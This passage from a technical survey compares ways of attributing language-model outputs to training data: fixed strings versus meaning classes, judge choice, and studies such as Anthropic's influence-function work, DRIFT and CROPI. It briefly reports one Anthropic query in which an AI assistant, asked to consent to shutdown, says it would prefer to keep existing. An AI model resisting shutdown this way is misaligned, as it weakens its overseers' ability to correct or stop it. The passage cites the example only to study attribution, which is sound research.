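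Farquhar and colleagues mostly avoid the effect of length by splitting each biography into separate claims, having a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampling short replies to those questions. The same method would turn the claim about 1913 into "When was Canberra founded?", and it would be easy to judge whether a reply belongs to the class. But this changes the prompt, so the scores no longer apply to claims the model makes unasked in a longer answer. Writing good questions was also the main source of errors in their procedure.

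### Testing sensitivity by swapping judges

A researcher can test whether the choice of judge matters with little extra computation. The sampled answers don't depend on the judge, so a second judge can assess the same batch. Only the weights on the gradients change, and computing the new scores takes one more multiplication by the inverse Hessian. If the same documents rank highest under both judges, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of them the researcher used.

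When the rankings differ, the answers on which the judges disagree account for the whole difference. Manchingal and colleagues call two answers surely equivalent if all five of their adapted models accept the pair, and possibly equivalent if at least one does. A panel of fixed judges can define a strict and a lenient class in the same way. Let $D$ be the set of answers that are in the lenient class but not in the strict one. Since influence is linear,

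$$I(z;P_{\text{lenient}}) - I(z;P_{\text{strict}}) = I(z;P_D).$$

In the Canberra example, suppose the strict judge rejects "It's Canberra" and the lenient judge accepts it. Document B's effect on the measured probability is −0.12 under the strict judge and 0 under the lenient one. The gap of 0.12 is Document B's effect on the probability of "It's Canberra", the one disputed answer. The researcher can then read the disputed answers and decide by hand which judge is right. A difference between judges is meaningful only if it exceeds the difference between two halves of the batch under the same judge.

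The second judge should be of a different kind, because similar judges may share their mistakes. When Bouchard and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smaller Flash-Lite, AUROC changed by at most 0.02, but with GPT-4o-mini it dropped by as much as 0.07. Chejarla similarly found that when a model answered a question wrongly, a second sample from the same model repeated the error 41 to 77% of the time, depending on the task, while a model from another family did so 19 to 44% of the time. For short answers, a string rule and a language model make a good pair, since they fail for different reasons.

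Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so it helps to label some verdicts by hand. For a rare meaning, researchers should label answers that the judge accepted. If they instead label 100 answers that don't name Canberra and find that the judge rejected them all, the false-accept rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If the model names Canberra 1% of the time, a 3% rate would mean that three-quarters of the accepted answers don't name it. Labelling 100 accepted answers would reveal this, and sorting them by wording would show whether the errors are concentrated in one style of answer.

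## Comparisons of what fixed-string attribution retrieves

A document's influence on one string is its influence on the meaning plus its influence on the choice of wording. If the wording term is usually small, a fixed string is a good enough target, and attribution needs neither samples nor a judge. A direct test would score the same documents for many wordings of one answer and measure how much the rankings differ. Most published comparisons use an easier test, which checks whether the documents that score highest for one string resemble it in words or in content.

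Retrieved documents may share words with the target string because the string's gradient contains a large wording term, because surface features dominate the training documents' gradients, or because the model learned the answer from texts that share its words. The resemblance therefore doesn't prove that the string was a bad target. Measuring class probability helps only with the first cause.

### Overlapping words in small models

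The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's 2023 study of pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one query, an AI assistant asked to consent to being shut down replies that it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the top 20 training sequences all shared short runs of tokens with the query but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One described Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing" without a bishop. For the largest model, the top sequences shared few tokens with the query but were related in theme. The highest-ranked was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

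A programming query, a binary search with its variables renamed A, B and C, showed the same change. The smallest model's top sequence repeated those letters, while one of the largest model's top sequences was a binary search in another programming language. But for simple factual queries, such as one that completed "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index", even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the relevant information. The question about Australia's capital is more like the inflation query than the one about being shut down.

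One of Anthropic's experiments comes fairly close to comparing two wordings. The researchers translated two queries, including the prompts, into Korean and Turkish, then rescored the ten English sequences that most influenced each original. In the smallest model, these sequences had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. Since a translation keeps the meaning and changes nearly every word, this suggests that the wording term shrinks as models grow. However, the experiment used only two queries and changed the prompts as well as the answers.

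Another experiment varied the training text and kept the string fixed as "Zorald Pfaff", the name completing a sentence about the first president of the fictional Republic of Astrobia. Training sentences that stated this fact in other words had a similar influence, as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the description made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

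Using class probability would probably not give these reversed sentences more credit. Every answer in the class follows the prompt, so the name always comes after the description, however the model words its answer. Anthropic suggests that a model represents what it has read and what it is about to predict in different layers, so learning in one order does not transfer to the other. It adds that full training might generalise across orders in ways that influence functions miss.

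More abstract matches are not always better, either. When Anthropic computed influence from only the middle layers, the top sequences became more thematic. The top one for the inflation query discussed the trade deficit and consumer confidence but never mentioned the Consumer Price Index, so it does a poor job of showing where the model learned the fact.

These results are only indirect evidence about class probability, because Anthropic ran attribution only on single strings. It also searched only a fraction of the training corpus and judged relevance mostly by reading the retrieved text.

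### Answer format against content

Kowal and colleagues attribute surface matches partly to the use of single test examples, but the training gradients may contribute just as much. Kim and colleagues investigated this by varying form and content separately. They put questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of programs, into seven answer formats. Two formats required a binary judgement, four required a choice among four labelled options, and one required JSON, a structured data format. Any two of the resulting 35 datasets could share a task, a kind of format, both or neither.

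They computed the gradient of the loss on the answer tokens for 64 examples from each dataset, leaving out the layers that hold the vocabulary so that two answers could not look similar just because they shared a token. They then averaged the cosine similarity between every example in one dataset and every example in another, and corrected for gradient noise within each dataset.

This gave average similarities of about 0.4 for pairs of datasets that shared a format, about zero for pairs that shared only a task, and −0.001 for pairs that shared neither. These figures are averages over eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Format also mattered more than task at ten pretraining checkpoints each of the OLMo and Pythia models, and after each stage of OLMo's later training. There was no sign of the fading with size that Anthropic had observed, but the largest model was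 only a quarter the size of Anthropic's.

The design is better suited to comparing tasks than to tracing facts. Comparing 64 examples with 64 others gives 4,096 pairs, of which at most 64 match a question with itself in another format. If the gradient for "Canberra" resembled the gradient for "B", the option that says Canberra, averaging over all the pairs would dilute that resemblance 64-fold. "Canberra" and "B" also answer different prompts, so they don't belong to the same meaning class. This study's evidence about class probability is therefore indirect too.

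Kim and colleagues also examined the output of LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of a target test. Its developers had released the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of three tests. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as in the pool, but this was an increase from only 0.9% to about 3%. Long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the MMLU selection. Relative to the pool, step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for a reasoning test, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for a question-answering test.

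Class probability would not have avoided this for MMLU, because the class of correct answers contains essentially one string, the letter. Contrasting the correct letter with a wrong one would work better, because it cancels whatever makes the model likely to answer with a letter in general.

Kim and colleagues suggest other remedies but don't test them. One is to put all the training examples into a single format before selecting from them, and another is to learn weights for the parameters that separate style from content. They also point out that examples in the target's format may raise test scores, but they object to interpreting the selected data as evidence of shared skills.

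### Sentences known to carry the property

Neither Anthropic nor Kim and colleagues knew which documents had taught a model the behaviour they studied. To establish this for their own models, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that carried a grammatical property or a fact. They kept only the test items that the first model alone got right, and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences were among those removed.

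The models in the grammar tests were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. At the largest training size, removing sentences with reflexive pronouns cut accuracy on pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" from 75% to 50%, which is chance. Facts were harder to remove. For each fact the model knew, the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and every mention of the less common entities, but accuracy on facts with support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. That left 261 facts to trace in Wikipedia and 52 in the other corpus.

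For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that came from the removed set. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the correction to the eigenvalues. The rankings use the influence contrast between the correct sentence and its minimally changed partner.

| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
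| Words that need a negation or similar context ("not playing anymore") | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

For facts, the best method reached 35% on the openly licensed corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

The baseline was BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It scored 100% on reflexives, did about as well as the best influence method on word order in questions, and did worse than that method on everything else. The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had found the reflexive sentences by searching for the pronouns, and the two sentences in each test pair differ only in the pronoun. On facts, subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris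 is in France" leaves little more than a search for "France", which puts BM25 at a disadvantage. Influence scores therefore pick up more than shared words, though the comparison on facts makes their advantage look larger than it is.

The sentences that K-FAC retrieved still had similar wording to the query. Among those that had the right grammatical property, 96% contained the same reflexive as the test sentence, and 79% contained the same negation-dependent word. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. A sentence about Warsaw that never mentions Poland may still make the model more likely to answer "Warsaw" to any question about a city.

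Other matches look like artefacts. About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think this happens because every gradient is rescaled to length 1, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. Changing the measurement would not fix this, because the problem comes from rescaling the training gradients.

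The most relevant comparison for class probability is between ranking by the contrast between a correct sentence and its incorrect partner and the usual ranking, which uses the correct sentence alone. For facts, quantifiers and word order in questions, the two rankings found the removed sentences about equally well. For reflexives and negation-dependent words, the usual ranking did much worse. Most of what it retrieved in those cases must have come from features that the correct sentence shares with its ungrammatical partner, such as vocabulary and subject matter.

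This evidence is also indirect. The shared features include the subject matter, which a meaning class would keep, and the comparison does not vary the wording of the correct sentence. The fact benchmark would allow a better test because it includes three wordings of each fact, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". If the wording term is small, the three versions should give similar rankings of the training sentences.

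Such a test would need to allow for differences unrelated to wording. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of computing K-FAC or EK-FAC scores on 16 queries. The scores from query batching, a shortcut Anthropic introduced, had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others. Two studies could therefore retrieve different documents for the same string just because their software differs.

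### The model's own answers as targets

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve an already fine-tuned model by training it further on the most useful tenth of its original fine-tuning data. Influence methods usually find such data by measuring the loss on reference answers from outside the model, but DRIFT changes the target to answers that the model wrote itself.

1. Sample 8 or 32 answers to each of about 8,500 questions, mostly in mathematics, with some on code, reasoning and general knowledge.
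2. Check each answer automatically, and give it a weight of +1 if it is correct and −1 if not.
3. Average the weighted gradients of the answers' log-probabilities, and score every training example by the inner product of its gradient with this average.
4. Correct the scores for the size of the training example's gradient, because examples with very large gradients otherwise dominate the ranking.
5. Continue training on the top 10%.

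DRIFT targets a class probability, although Wang and colleagues don't describe it this way. They weight correct answers +1 and incorrect answers −1, which is twice the +0.5 and −0.5 obtained by subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from verdicts of 1 and 0. The average weighted gradient therefore estimates $2\,\nabla P$, where $P$ is the probability of a correct answer in any wording. The match is not exact, because they sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p, which changes the distribution of answers.

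The method was tested on two 7-billion-parameter models, Olmo3 and OpenR1. The table gives the average accuracy on eight benchmarks after further training on the selected data.

| How the training data was chosen | Olmo3 | OpenR1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.17 | 57.23 |
| A random tenth | 38.88 | 57.40 |
| One reference answer per question | 38.66 | 57.66 |
| One correct sample per question | 39.35 | 57.87 |
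| All correct samples | 39.59 | 57.87 |
| All samples, correct +1 and incorrect −1 | 40.12 | 58.66 |
| All samples, each +1 | 38.86 | 57.75 |

The full method gained 0.95 points on Olmo3 and 1.43 on OpenR1, with larger gains on the four benchmarks that supplied no questions. Replacing the reference answer with one correct sample accounts for 0.69 and 0.21 points of these gains, respectively. These effects are small, given that training on a random tenth of the data changed the averages by −0.29 and +0.17.

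Using all correct samples instead of one is the closest thing here to replacing a fixed string with a meaning class. It added 0.24 points on one model and nothing on the other, as the theory predicts for a large pool of questions. A correct answer sampled from the model gives the right influence scores on average, and the errors from individual wordings largely cancel over thousands of questions. These errors don't cancel when a researcher asks why a model gave one particular answer, so this result gives no reason to expect a single sample to be enough in that case.

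Counting incorrect samples as −1 added more, 0.53 and 0.79 points. This acts as a baseline, so it should not change the direction of the expected gradient. The benefit probably comes from lower noise or from cancelling some of the distortion that the sampling settings introduce.

Wang and colleagues give two explanations for the advantage of the model's own answers. The more convincing one is that reference answers often reason in a style the model doesn't use, so much of their gradient concerns that style, which is the wording term again. The other is that influence functions are accurate only for small changes to the parameters, and they argue that making an outside answer likely would take a large change. In support, they report that the average gradient of the reference answers was 40 to 60 times as long as that of the model's own samples. But in the influence formula, the parameters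 move because a training example gains weight. The measured string only determines how to score that movement, and multiplying the measurement gradient by a constant does not change the ranking.

The treatment of the training gradients mattered about as much as the choice of target. Without the correction in step 4, Olmo3 reached 39.26, 0.86 points below the full method. One training example, which answered a question about a condiment with "Ketchup" followed by random letters, ranked in the top 0.04% before the correction and around the top 34% afterwards.

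Wang and colleagues also suggest that DRIFT finds shared reasoning instead of shared words. Their main example is a question about a piecewise function. The top training example for it was a word problem about a computer's processing power that required solving a polynomial inequality. The match is encouraging, but they don't measure word overlap across the whole selection.

### Samples that nobody has sorted by meaning

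Using the model's own answers is not enough to make attribution track meaning. In the last row of the table, every sample has weight +1, correct or not, and accuracy fell back to about the level obtained with the reference answers. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected gradient of such a target is zero. They present this as an advantage because it keeps the implied parameter change small, but it also means the target contains no information about any behaviour.

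The four-answer model from the theory section illustrates the problem. Document A, the encyclopedia entry, scores 0.5 on every Canberra answer and −0.5 on every Sydney answer, so its expected score over unsorted samples is zero. In a batch of ten, A's average score is 0.1 if six answers say Canberra and −0.1 if four do. The sign depends on chance, and a larger batch only brings the score closer to zero.

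If sampling and gradient computation use different temperatures, the average is nonzero but not useful. When a researcher samples at DRIFT's temperature of 0.6 and computes gradients at temperature 1, document B, the page of casual conversation, gets an average score of about −0.06, while document A's stays at zero. The unsorted target then ranks documents by their effect on wording and does not reflect the difference between the two cities.

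A single unsorted sample is a fixed string, and its attribution scores correctly describe that string, but the string may express any of the meanings that the model produces. Sorting is unnecessary only if the researcher wants to explain that exact output.

### When the words themselves are the question

Word matching is sometimes exactly what a researcher wants, though it looked like a defect in the shutdown query. The clearest case is verbatim memorisation, where it is the correct result. Anthropic chose six queries in which the model completes a famous passage, including the Gettysburg Address and the first line of *Anna Karenina*. For every model size, the top training sequences always contained the passage itself.

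Attribution for the probability of a meaning doesn't show whether a page makes a model more likely to quote a text or to paraphrase it. Suppose a model that is asked how *Anna Karenina* begins quotes the first line with probability 0.60 and paraphrases it with probability 0.30. Training on a page that contains the exact sentence moves 0.05 of probability from the paraphrases to the quotation, and training on a study guide that paraphrases the line moves 0.05 the other way. The total probability of expressing the meaning stays at 0.90 in each case, so both pages would score zero. Someone investigating copied text needs the fixed-string result, which is that the log-probability of the quotation rises by 0.08 with the first page and falls by 0.09 with the second.

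Attribution for a fixed string can also provide evidence against copying. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports no clear case in which an assistant's answer reproduced a whole training sentence, except in tests such as famous quotations. The influence of any one training sequence was much smaller than the information content of a typical sentence, so the model did not seem to be reciting. Averaging over paraphrases would weaken this check for copying, because a copied passage matches only one of them.

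Grammar is another case where the exact words matter. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in form, which is what Sindlinger and colleagues and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* set out to explain. A judge that accepted any sentence about a boy injuring himself would discard that difference. For such questions, a contrast between two fixed strings is a better target than the probability of a meaning.

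## Studies that attribute the chance of a correct answer

Most of the studies compared so far attribute the probability of a fixed string. Reinforcement learning researchers have come closer to attributing the probability of a meaning, because they want to know which training data make a model reach the right answer, whatever words it uses to get there.

### Expected reward as a class probability

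In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes a solution to a problem and a program compares the final answer with a reference. The reward $r(s)$ for a completion $s$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on that problem is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[r(s)] = \sum_s p(s)\,r(s) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s) = P,$$

where $C$ is the class of all completions that end in the correct answer. Papers in this field describe the same quantity in both ways. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) defines the goal of training as the expected agreement between a sampled response and the reference answer, while *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) defines a success probability as the chance that a sampled output passes a yes-or-no check. Finding the data that raise expected reward is thus the same task as finding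 the data that raise this class probability.

The answer checker serves as the equivalence judge. It makes few errors because checking whether two numbers are equal is much easier than deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. It also always returns the same result for the same answer.

Format can still matter, since many checkers look for the answer in a marked place, such as a box at the end. If a model finds the right number in 60% of its solutions but boxes it in only three-quarters of those, the checker marks 45% of its solutions correct. Training that only teaches the model to box its answers could raise this to 60% without improving its mathematics.

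### Choosing practice problems by influence

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, asked which of 47,000 mathematics problems a model should train on to improve at a chosen benchmark. Each training item is a problem without a solution text, so the model writes its own solutions and learns from whether a checker marks them correct.

Let $P_x$ be the probability of solving training problem $x$, and $P_t$ the probability of solving test problem $t$. A training step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $\eta\,\nabla P_x$. To first order, the test probability becomes

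$$P_t(\theta + \eta\,\nabla P_x) \approx P_t(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla P_t^{\top}\,\nabla P_x,$$

so the influence of $x$ on $t$ is the inner product $\nabla P_t^{\top}\,\nabla P_x$. Unlike the influence formula for documents, this has no inverse Hessian, and the gradient on the training side is also that of a class probability. It estimates the effect of one more step of practice, not the effect of retraining without the problem.

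The score-function estimator can estimate both gradients, but it needs new solutions to every problem whenever the model changes. Zhu and colleagues took 320 seconds to generate a batch of solutions and 36 seconds to compute its gradients, so they sampled solutions once, from the original model, and reused them throughout training.

Reusing old samples calls for a correction. Importance weights for whole solutions would vary wildly over thousands of tokens, so Zhu and colleagues correct each token separately. For $K$ stored solutions, where solution $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, their estimate is

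$$\hat g_x = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i}\rho_{ij}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_{ij} \mid c_{ij}).$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the problem and the tokens before $y_{ij}$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the current model's probability for $y_{ij}$ divided by the original model's. The weight $A_i$ is the verdict after GRPO's normalisation.

The per-token ratio reduces the variance but introduces a bias, because the opening words of each solution still come from the original model. Suppose the original model began 20% of its answers about Australia's capital with "It's", and the current model begins 80% that way. The ratio corrects the choice of city after "It's" but not how often "It's" appears, so a training item that improves that choice gets a quarter of the credit it should.

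The estimate's ratings of possible openings are also out of date. If the original model usually continued "It's" with "Sydney" and the current one continues it with "Canberra", the estimate will still count "It's" as a bad opening.

Zhu and colleagues compared stored-sample and fresh-sample gradients for 50 problems after 200 training steps. The cosine similarity exceeded 0.6 for 40 of them. They also used each kind of gradient to list the 10% of problems most similar to each problem. The two kinds of list shared only 29% of their entries, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Some of that disagreement may be sampling noise, which would also appear between two fresh batches. Either way, the stored-sample estimate is better at finding a roughly useful direction than at ranking individual problems.

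Stored samples also provide no gradient for some problems. If a problem's stored solutions are all right or all wrong, its estimated gradient stays at zero even after the current model starts to get mixed results on it. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, only about 19,000 of the 47,000 problems remained.

The full method, CROPI, rescored the problems every 200 steps and trained on the highest-scoring tenth. The table gives the smaller model's average accuracy on the two target benchmarks. This average started at 64.24%.

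| Training problems | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 68.04 | 69.42 |
| A random tenth, redrawn in each phase | 67.29 | 68.04 |
| A tenth chosen for intermediate difficulty | 68.31 | 69.07 |
| Top tenth by influence, scored once at the start | 68.56 | 68.70 |
| Top tenth by influence, rescored in each phase (CROPI) | 69.49 | 70.26 |

Selecting problems by influence clearly beat selecting them at random, but much of the advantage came from recomputing the influence scores as the model changed. CROPI reached the same accuracy as training on all problems in 2.66 times fewer steps, or about 2.2 times less computing time when selection is included. With equal time budgets of 12 to 24 hours, its lead was 0.6 to 0.9 points. After 600 steps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CROPI scored 1.2 points higher than one trained on all problems.

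Like DRIFT's results, these support using class probability as a target for choosing data in bulk, but they provide less evidence about tracing a single answer. They also leave open whether the influence scores reflect content or form. When the target was GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 71 of the top 100 training problems came from GSM8K's own training set at the start, and 99 did by step 800. Those problems share both a kind of mathematics and a style of question with the target, so either could explain their high scores.

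### One action or the whole outcome

The nearest thing to a contrast between a string and a class comes from agents that act in simulated worlds. An agent's policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ to each action $a$ in a situation $o$, much as a language model assigns probabilities to completions of a prompt. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, attributed two targets for such agents:

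$$\phi_{\text{action}} = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o), \qquad \phi_{\text{return}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat A(o,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big].$$

The action target is the log-probability of one chosen action in one situation, which corresponds to a fixed string. The return target is based on the total reward the agent collects. Its expectation is over situations and actions drawn from a frozen copy of the policy, and the advantage $\hat A$ estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation. The gradient of this target is a score-function estimate of the gradient of expected return when the policy's parameters equal those of the frozen copy. The advantage replaces the difference between the verdict and a baseline.

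A training record can count as harmful in attribution for one action but helpful in attribution for the outcome. Suppose a car approaching slow traffic brakes with probability 0.5, changes lanes with probability 0.3 and keeps its speed with probability 0.2, and only keeping its speed causes a crash. To first order, a record that raises the logit of changing lanes by one unit lowers the log-probability of braking by 0.3 but raises the probability of avoiding a crash by 0.06.

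Online reinforcement learning complicates attribution further because the agent collects its own training data. Each record changes the policy, which changes the situations the agent meets later. In each round, the agent fills a buffer with records of its actions and then trains on it. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by working with one buffer at a time. Their method scores a record by summing, over that round's training steps, the inner products between the record's training gradient and the target's gradient. The scores leave out any effect on later buffers, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear counterfactual interpretation.

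In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid to reach a goal, the records most harmful to the return often had an advantage estimate with the wrong sign, so training discouraged a good move or encouraged a bad one. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by continuing the game many times from the same positions to measure the true advantage. The equivalent for a language model would be a checker that marks correct solutions wrong.

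For the action target, the most influential records changed during training. When a simulated car was learning to slow down behind another vehicle, the top records early on were those in which slowing down had seemed to work well, or another action had seemed to work badly, regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records came from similar traffic situations. Near the end of training, the scores were mostly noise. The early pattern is a little like the token matches that Anthropic found for its smallest language model, in that the records share the action but not the circumstances.

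The analyses by Hu and colleagues show that the two targets correspond to different questions, but not how differently the targets would rank the same records, because the analyses were made in different environments. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction explicit by separating a single action from a behaviour, which it defines as any function that assigns a number to a policy. Its example is a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to a tenth of all requests, where the frequency needs explaining even though no single play does.

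Hu and colleagues also tested the return target by dropping records with negative scores before each update. Agents then needed 20 to 67% fewer rounds to match standard training, whereas dropping records at random made training worse. They then applied the method to a 2.7-billion-parameter language model being trained to write less toxic text, with a classifier's score as the reward. Filtering removed about half of the responses and cut the total running time to about a quarter. Toxicity also fell faster on other prompts when measured with a different detector, so the gain was not specific to the classifier used for the reward.

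Scores can work well for filtering without being accurate for individual records. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) retrained simulated robots for two rounds without subsets of their data, and the robots collected new data in the second round. One-round scores like those of Hu and colleagues had rank correlations of only 0.06 and 0.14 with the measured effects in two environments. Following each record's effect through the later updates raised the correlations to 0.19 and 0.22. Also modelling the change in later data added almost nothing. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) found that gradient size alone can produce results that look like successful attribution.

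### Problems that the model always or never solves

Practice on a problem has little effect if the model already solves it every time, and none if it never does. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, derived a formula for this under GRPO. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the sampled solutions is correct. The group's rewards then have mean $\alpha$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, so GRPO's weight is $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ for each correct solution and $-\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ for each incorrect one. Averaging the weighted gradients gives the update direction

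$$\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{hit}} - \bar g_{\text{miss}}\big),$$

where $\bar g_{\text{hit}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{miss}}$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and incorrect solutions. The problem's influence on any test question is the inner product of this direction with the test question's gradient. It is zero when $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, and if the difference in brackets stays the same, it is largest at $\alpha = 0.5$. The derivation assumes that the model takes one step on each fresh batch and that the penalty for drifting from the original model is negligible.

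The square root appears because GRPO divides by the standard deviation after subtracting the mean. If it only subtracted the mean, the factor would be $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. A problem with one correct solution out of eight has 66% of the maximum factor under GRPO and 44% without the division. The factor varies between training problems, so it can change their ranking.

For a test question, let $P$ be the class probability, here the probability that the model answers correctly. Let $D$ be the expected gradient of the log-probability of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one. Then $\nabla P = P(1-P)\,D$. The gradients of other measurements are $D$ multiplied by other factors.

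| Measurement on the test question | Factor | $P = 0.02$ | $P = 0.50$ | $P = 0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $P(1-P)$ | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Log-probability | $1-P$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward normalised as in GRPO | $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$ | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Cen and colleagues normalise the test side as well, so their influence score contains a square root for each side. As before, the test-side factor affects rankings only when a researcher pools several questions.

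A model that has never answered a question correctly can still learn the answer from a document. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital eight times and never names Canberra. The model learns nothing from GRPO on that question, but ordinary training on a page that states the fact could raise the probability of "Canberra" straight away, because the gradient of the page's text does not depend on whether the model has ever answered correctly.

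Zhu and colleagues remove the factor on the training side by rescaling each problem's gradient to length 1. As a result, the current model's accuracy on their top 100 problems for the MATH benchmark was 75% at the start of training and 87% later, rather than near 50%. However, a high score after rescaling shows only that a problem moves the model in a useful direction, not how strongly.

Cen and colleagues used their formula to explain why some models gain more than others from reinforcement learning. They added examples of reflection and of working through subgoals to a 1.5-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems from 44.8% to 91.4%, compared with 40.2% to 46.2% for the same model with ordinary fine-tuning data. The model trained on the added examples had more problems with mixed results and higher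 estimated influence per step, as the formula would suggest. But those examples also taught useful ways of reasoning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the square root.

### A test with robots

CUPID, a method for choosing robot training data, resembles the attribution of documents more closely than the studies of mathematics do. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) trained robots to imitate a fixed set of human demonstrations, much as a language model learns to predict a fixed set of texts. It then had the robots attempt a task and scored each attempt 1 for success and −1 for failure. As with DRIFT's weights of +1 and −1, ranking training data by influence on the expected score gives the same order as ranking it by influence on the success rate $P$. To calculate a demonstration's influence on the expected score, CUPID multiplies each attempt's score by the demonstration's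 influence on the log-probabilities of the actions taken, then averages over the attempts. The calculation includes an approximate inverse Hessian.

Agia and colleagues retrained the robots on the highest-scoring demonstrations and tested them again. In one task, a robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background happened to coincide with horizontal pulling, and the robot had learned to rely on the background. Filtering the demonstrations raised its success rate from 44% to 84% over 25 trials, a gain too large to be due to chance. In simulation, the rankings of demonstrations stabilized after 25 to 100 attempts, depending on the task.

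In another experiment, a robot that had learned to slide a bin under a shelf failed every time after the researchers changed how the bin's weight was distributed. Using only these failures, CUPID favoured demonstrations of lifting the bin, and the retrained robot succeeded in 84 to 88% of trials. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the expected log-probability gradient of a failed attempt is $-\nabla P/(1-P)$, which is close to zero when success is almost impossible, so 25 failures should yield mostly noise. The explanation may be that these robots used diffusion models, whose log-probabilities are usually approximated. Approximate gradients need not average to zero over the robot's own actions, so they may have carried information about which demonstrations the robot was copying. This would not work for a language model, because its log-probabilities are exact.

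### From checked answers to free text

The same estimator applies if a judge of meaning replaces the answer checker, but the reliability of the verdicts changes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) covers training in which a model assesses each response against a rubric of weighted criteria, because no exact check exists. It concludes that such training is robust to erroneous rewards, but does not determine which errors cause which outcomes. This is reassuring for training on many prompts, but the main concern for attribution remains, because a judge that favours one wording can change how documents are ranked for a single answer. A rubric also changes the target from one class probability to a weighted combination of several, one for each criterion.

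Mathematical answers are short, and a program can recognise most ways of writing the same number. It is therefore clear which answers belong to the class, which is rarely true for explanations or opinions. However, a model can guess a short answer correctly by chance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gives a class probability of 0.25, and a training item can raise this by making the correct letter more likely for reasons unrelated to the question.

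Grouping solutions by their final answer ignores the reasoning before it. Two solutions that end in "24" may have almost no sentences in common, and the group includes solutions that reach 24 through mistakes that cancel. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by sound reasoning with probability 0.4 and by flawed reasoning with probability 0.1. A training item that shifts 0.05 of probability from sound to flawed solutions leaves the probability of a correct answer at 0.5. If the reasoning matters, the judge has to read it, which again requires comparing free text.

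*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) tries to distinguish between correct solutions without such a judge. It gives a correct solution extra reward if its gradient aligns with the reference answer's gradient more closely than the average correct solution's does. This may improve training, but the reward depends on the model's own gradients, so it changes whenever the model does and cannot define a fixed class.

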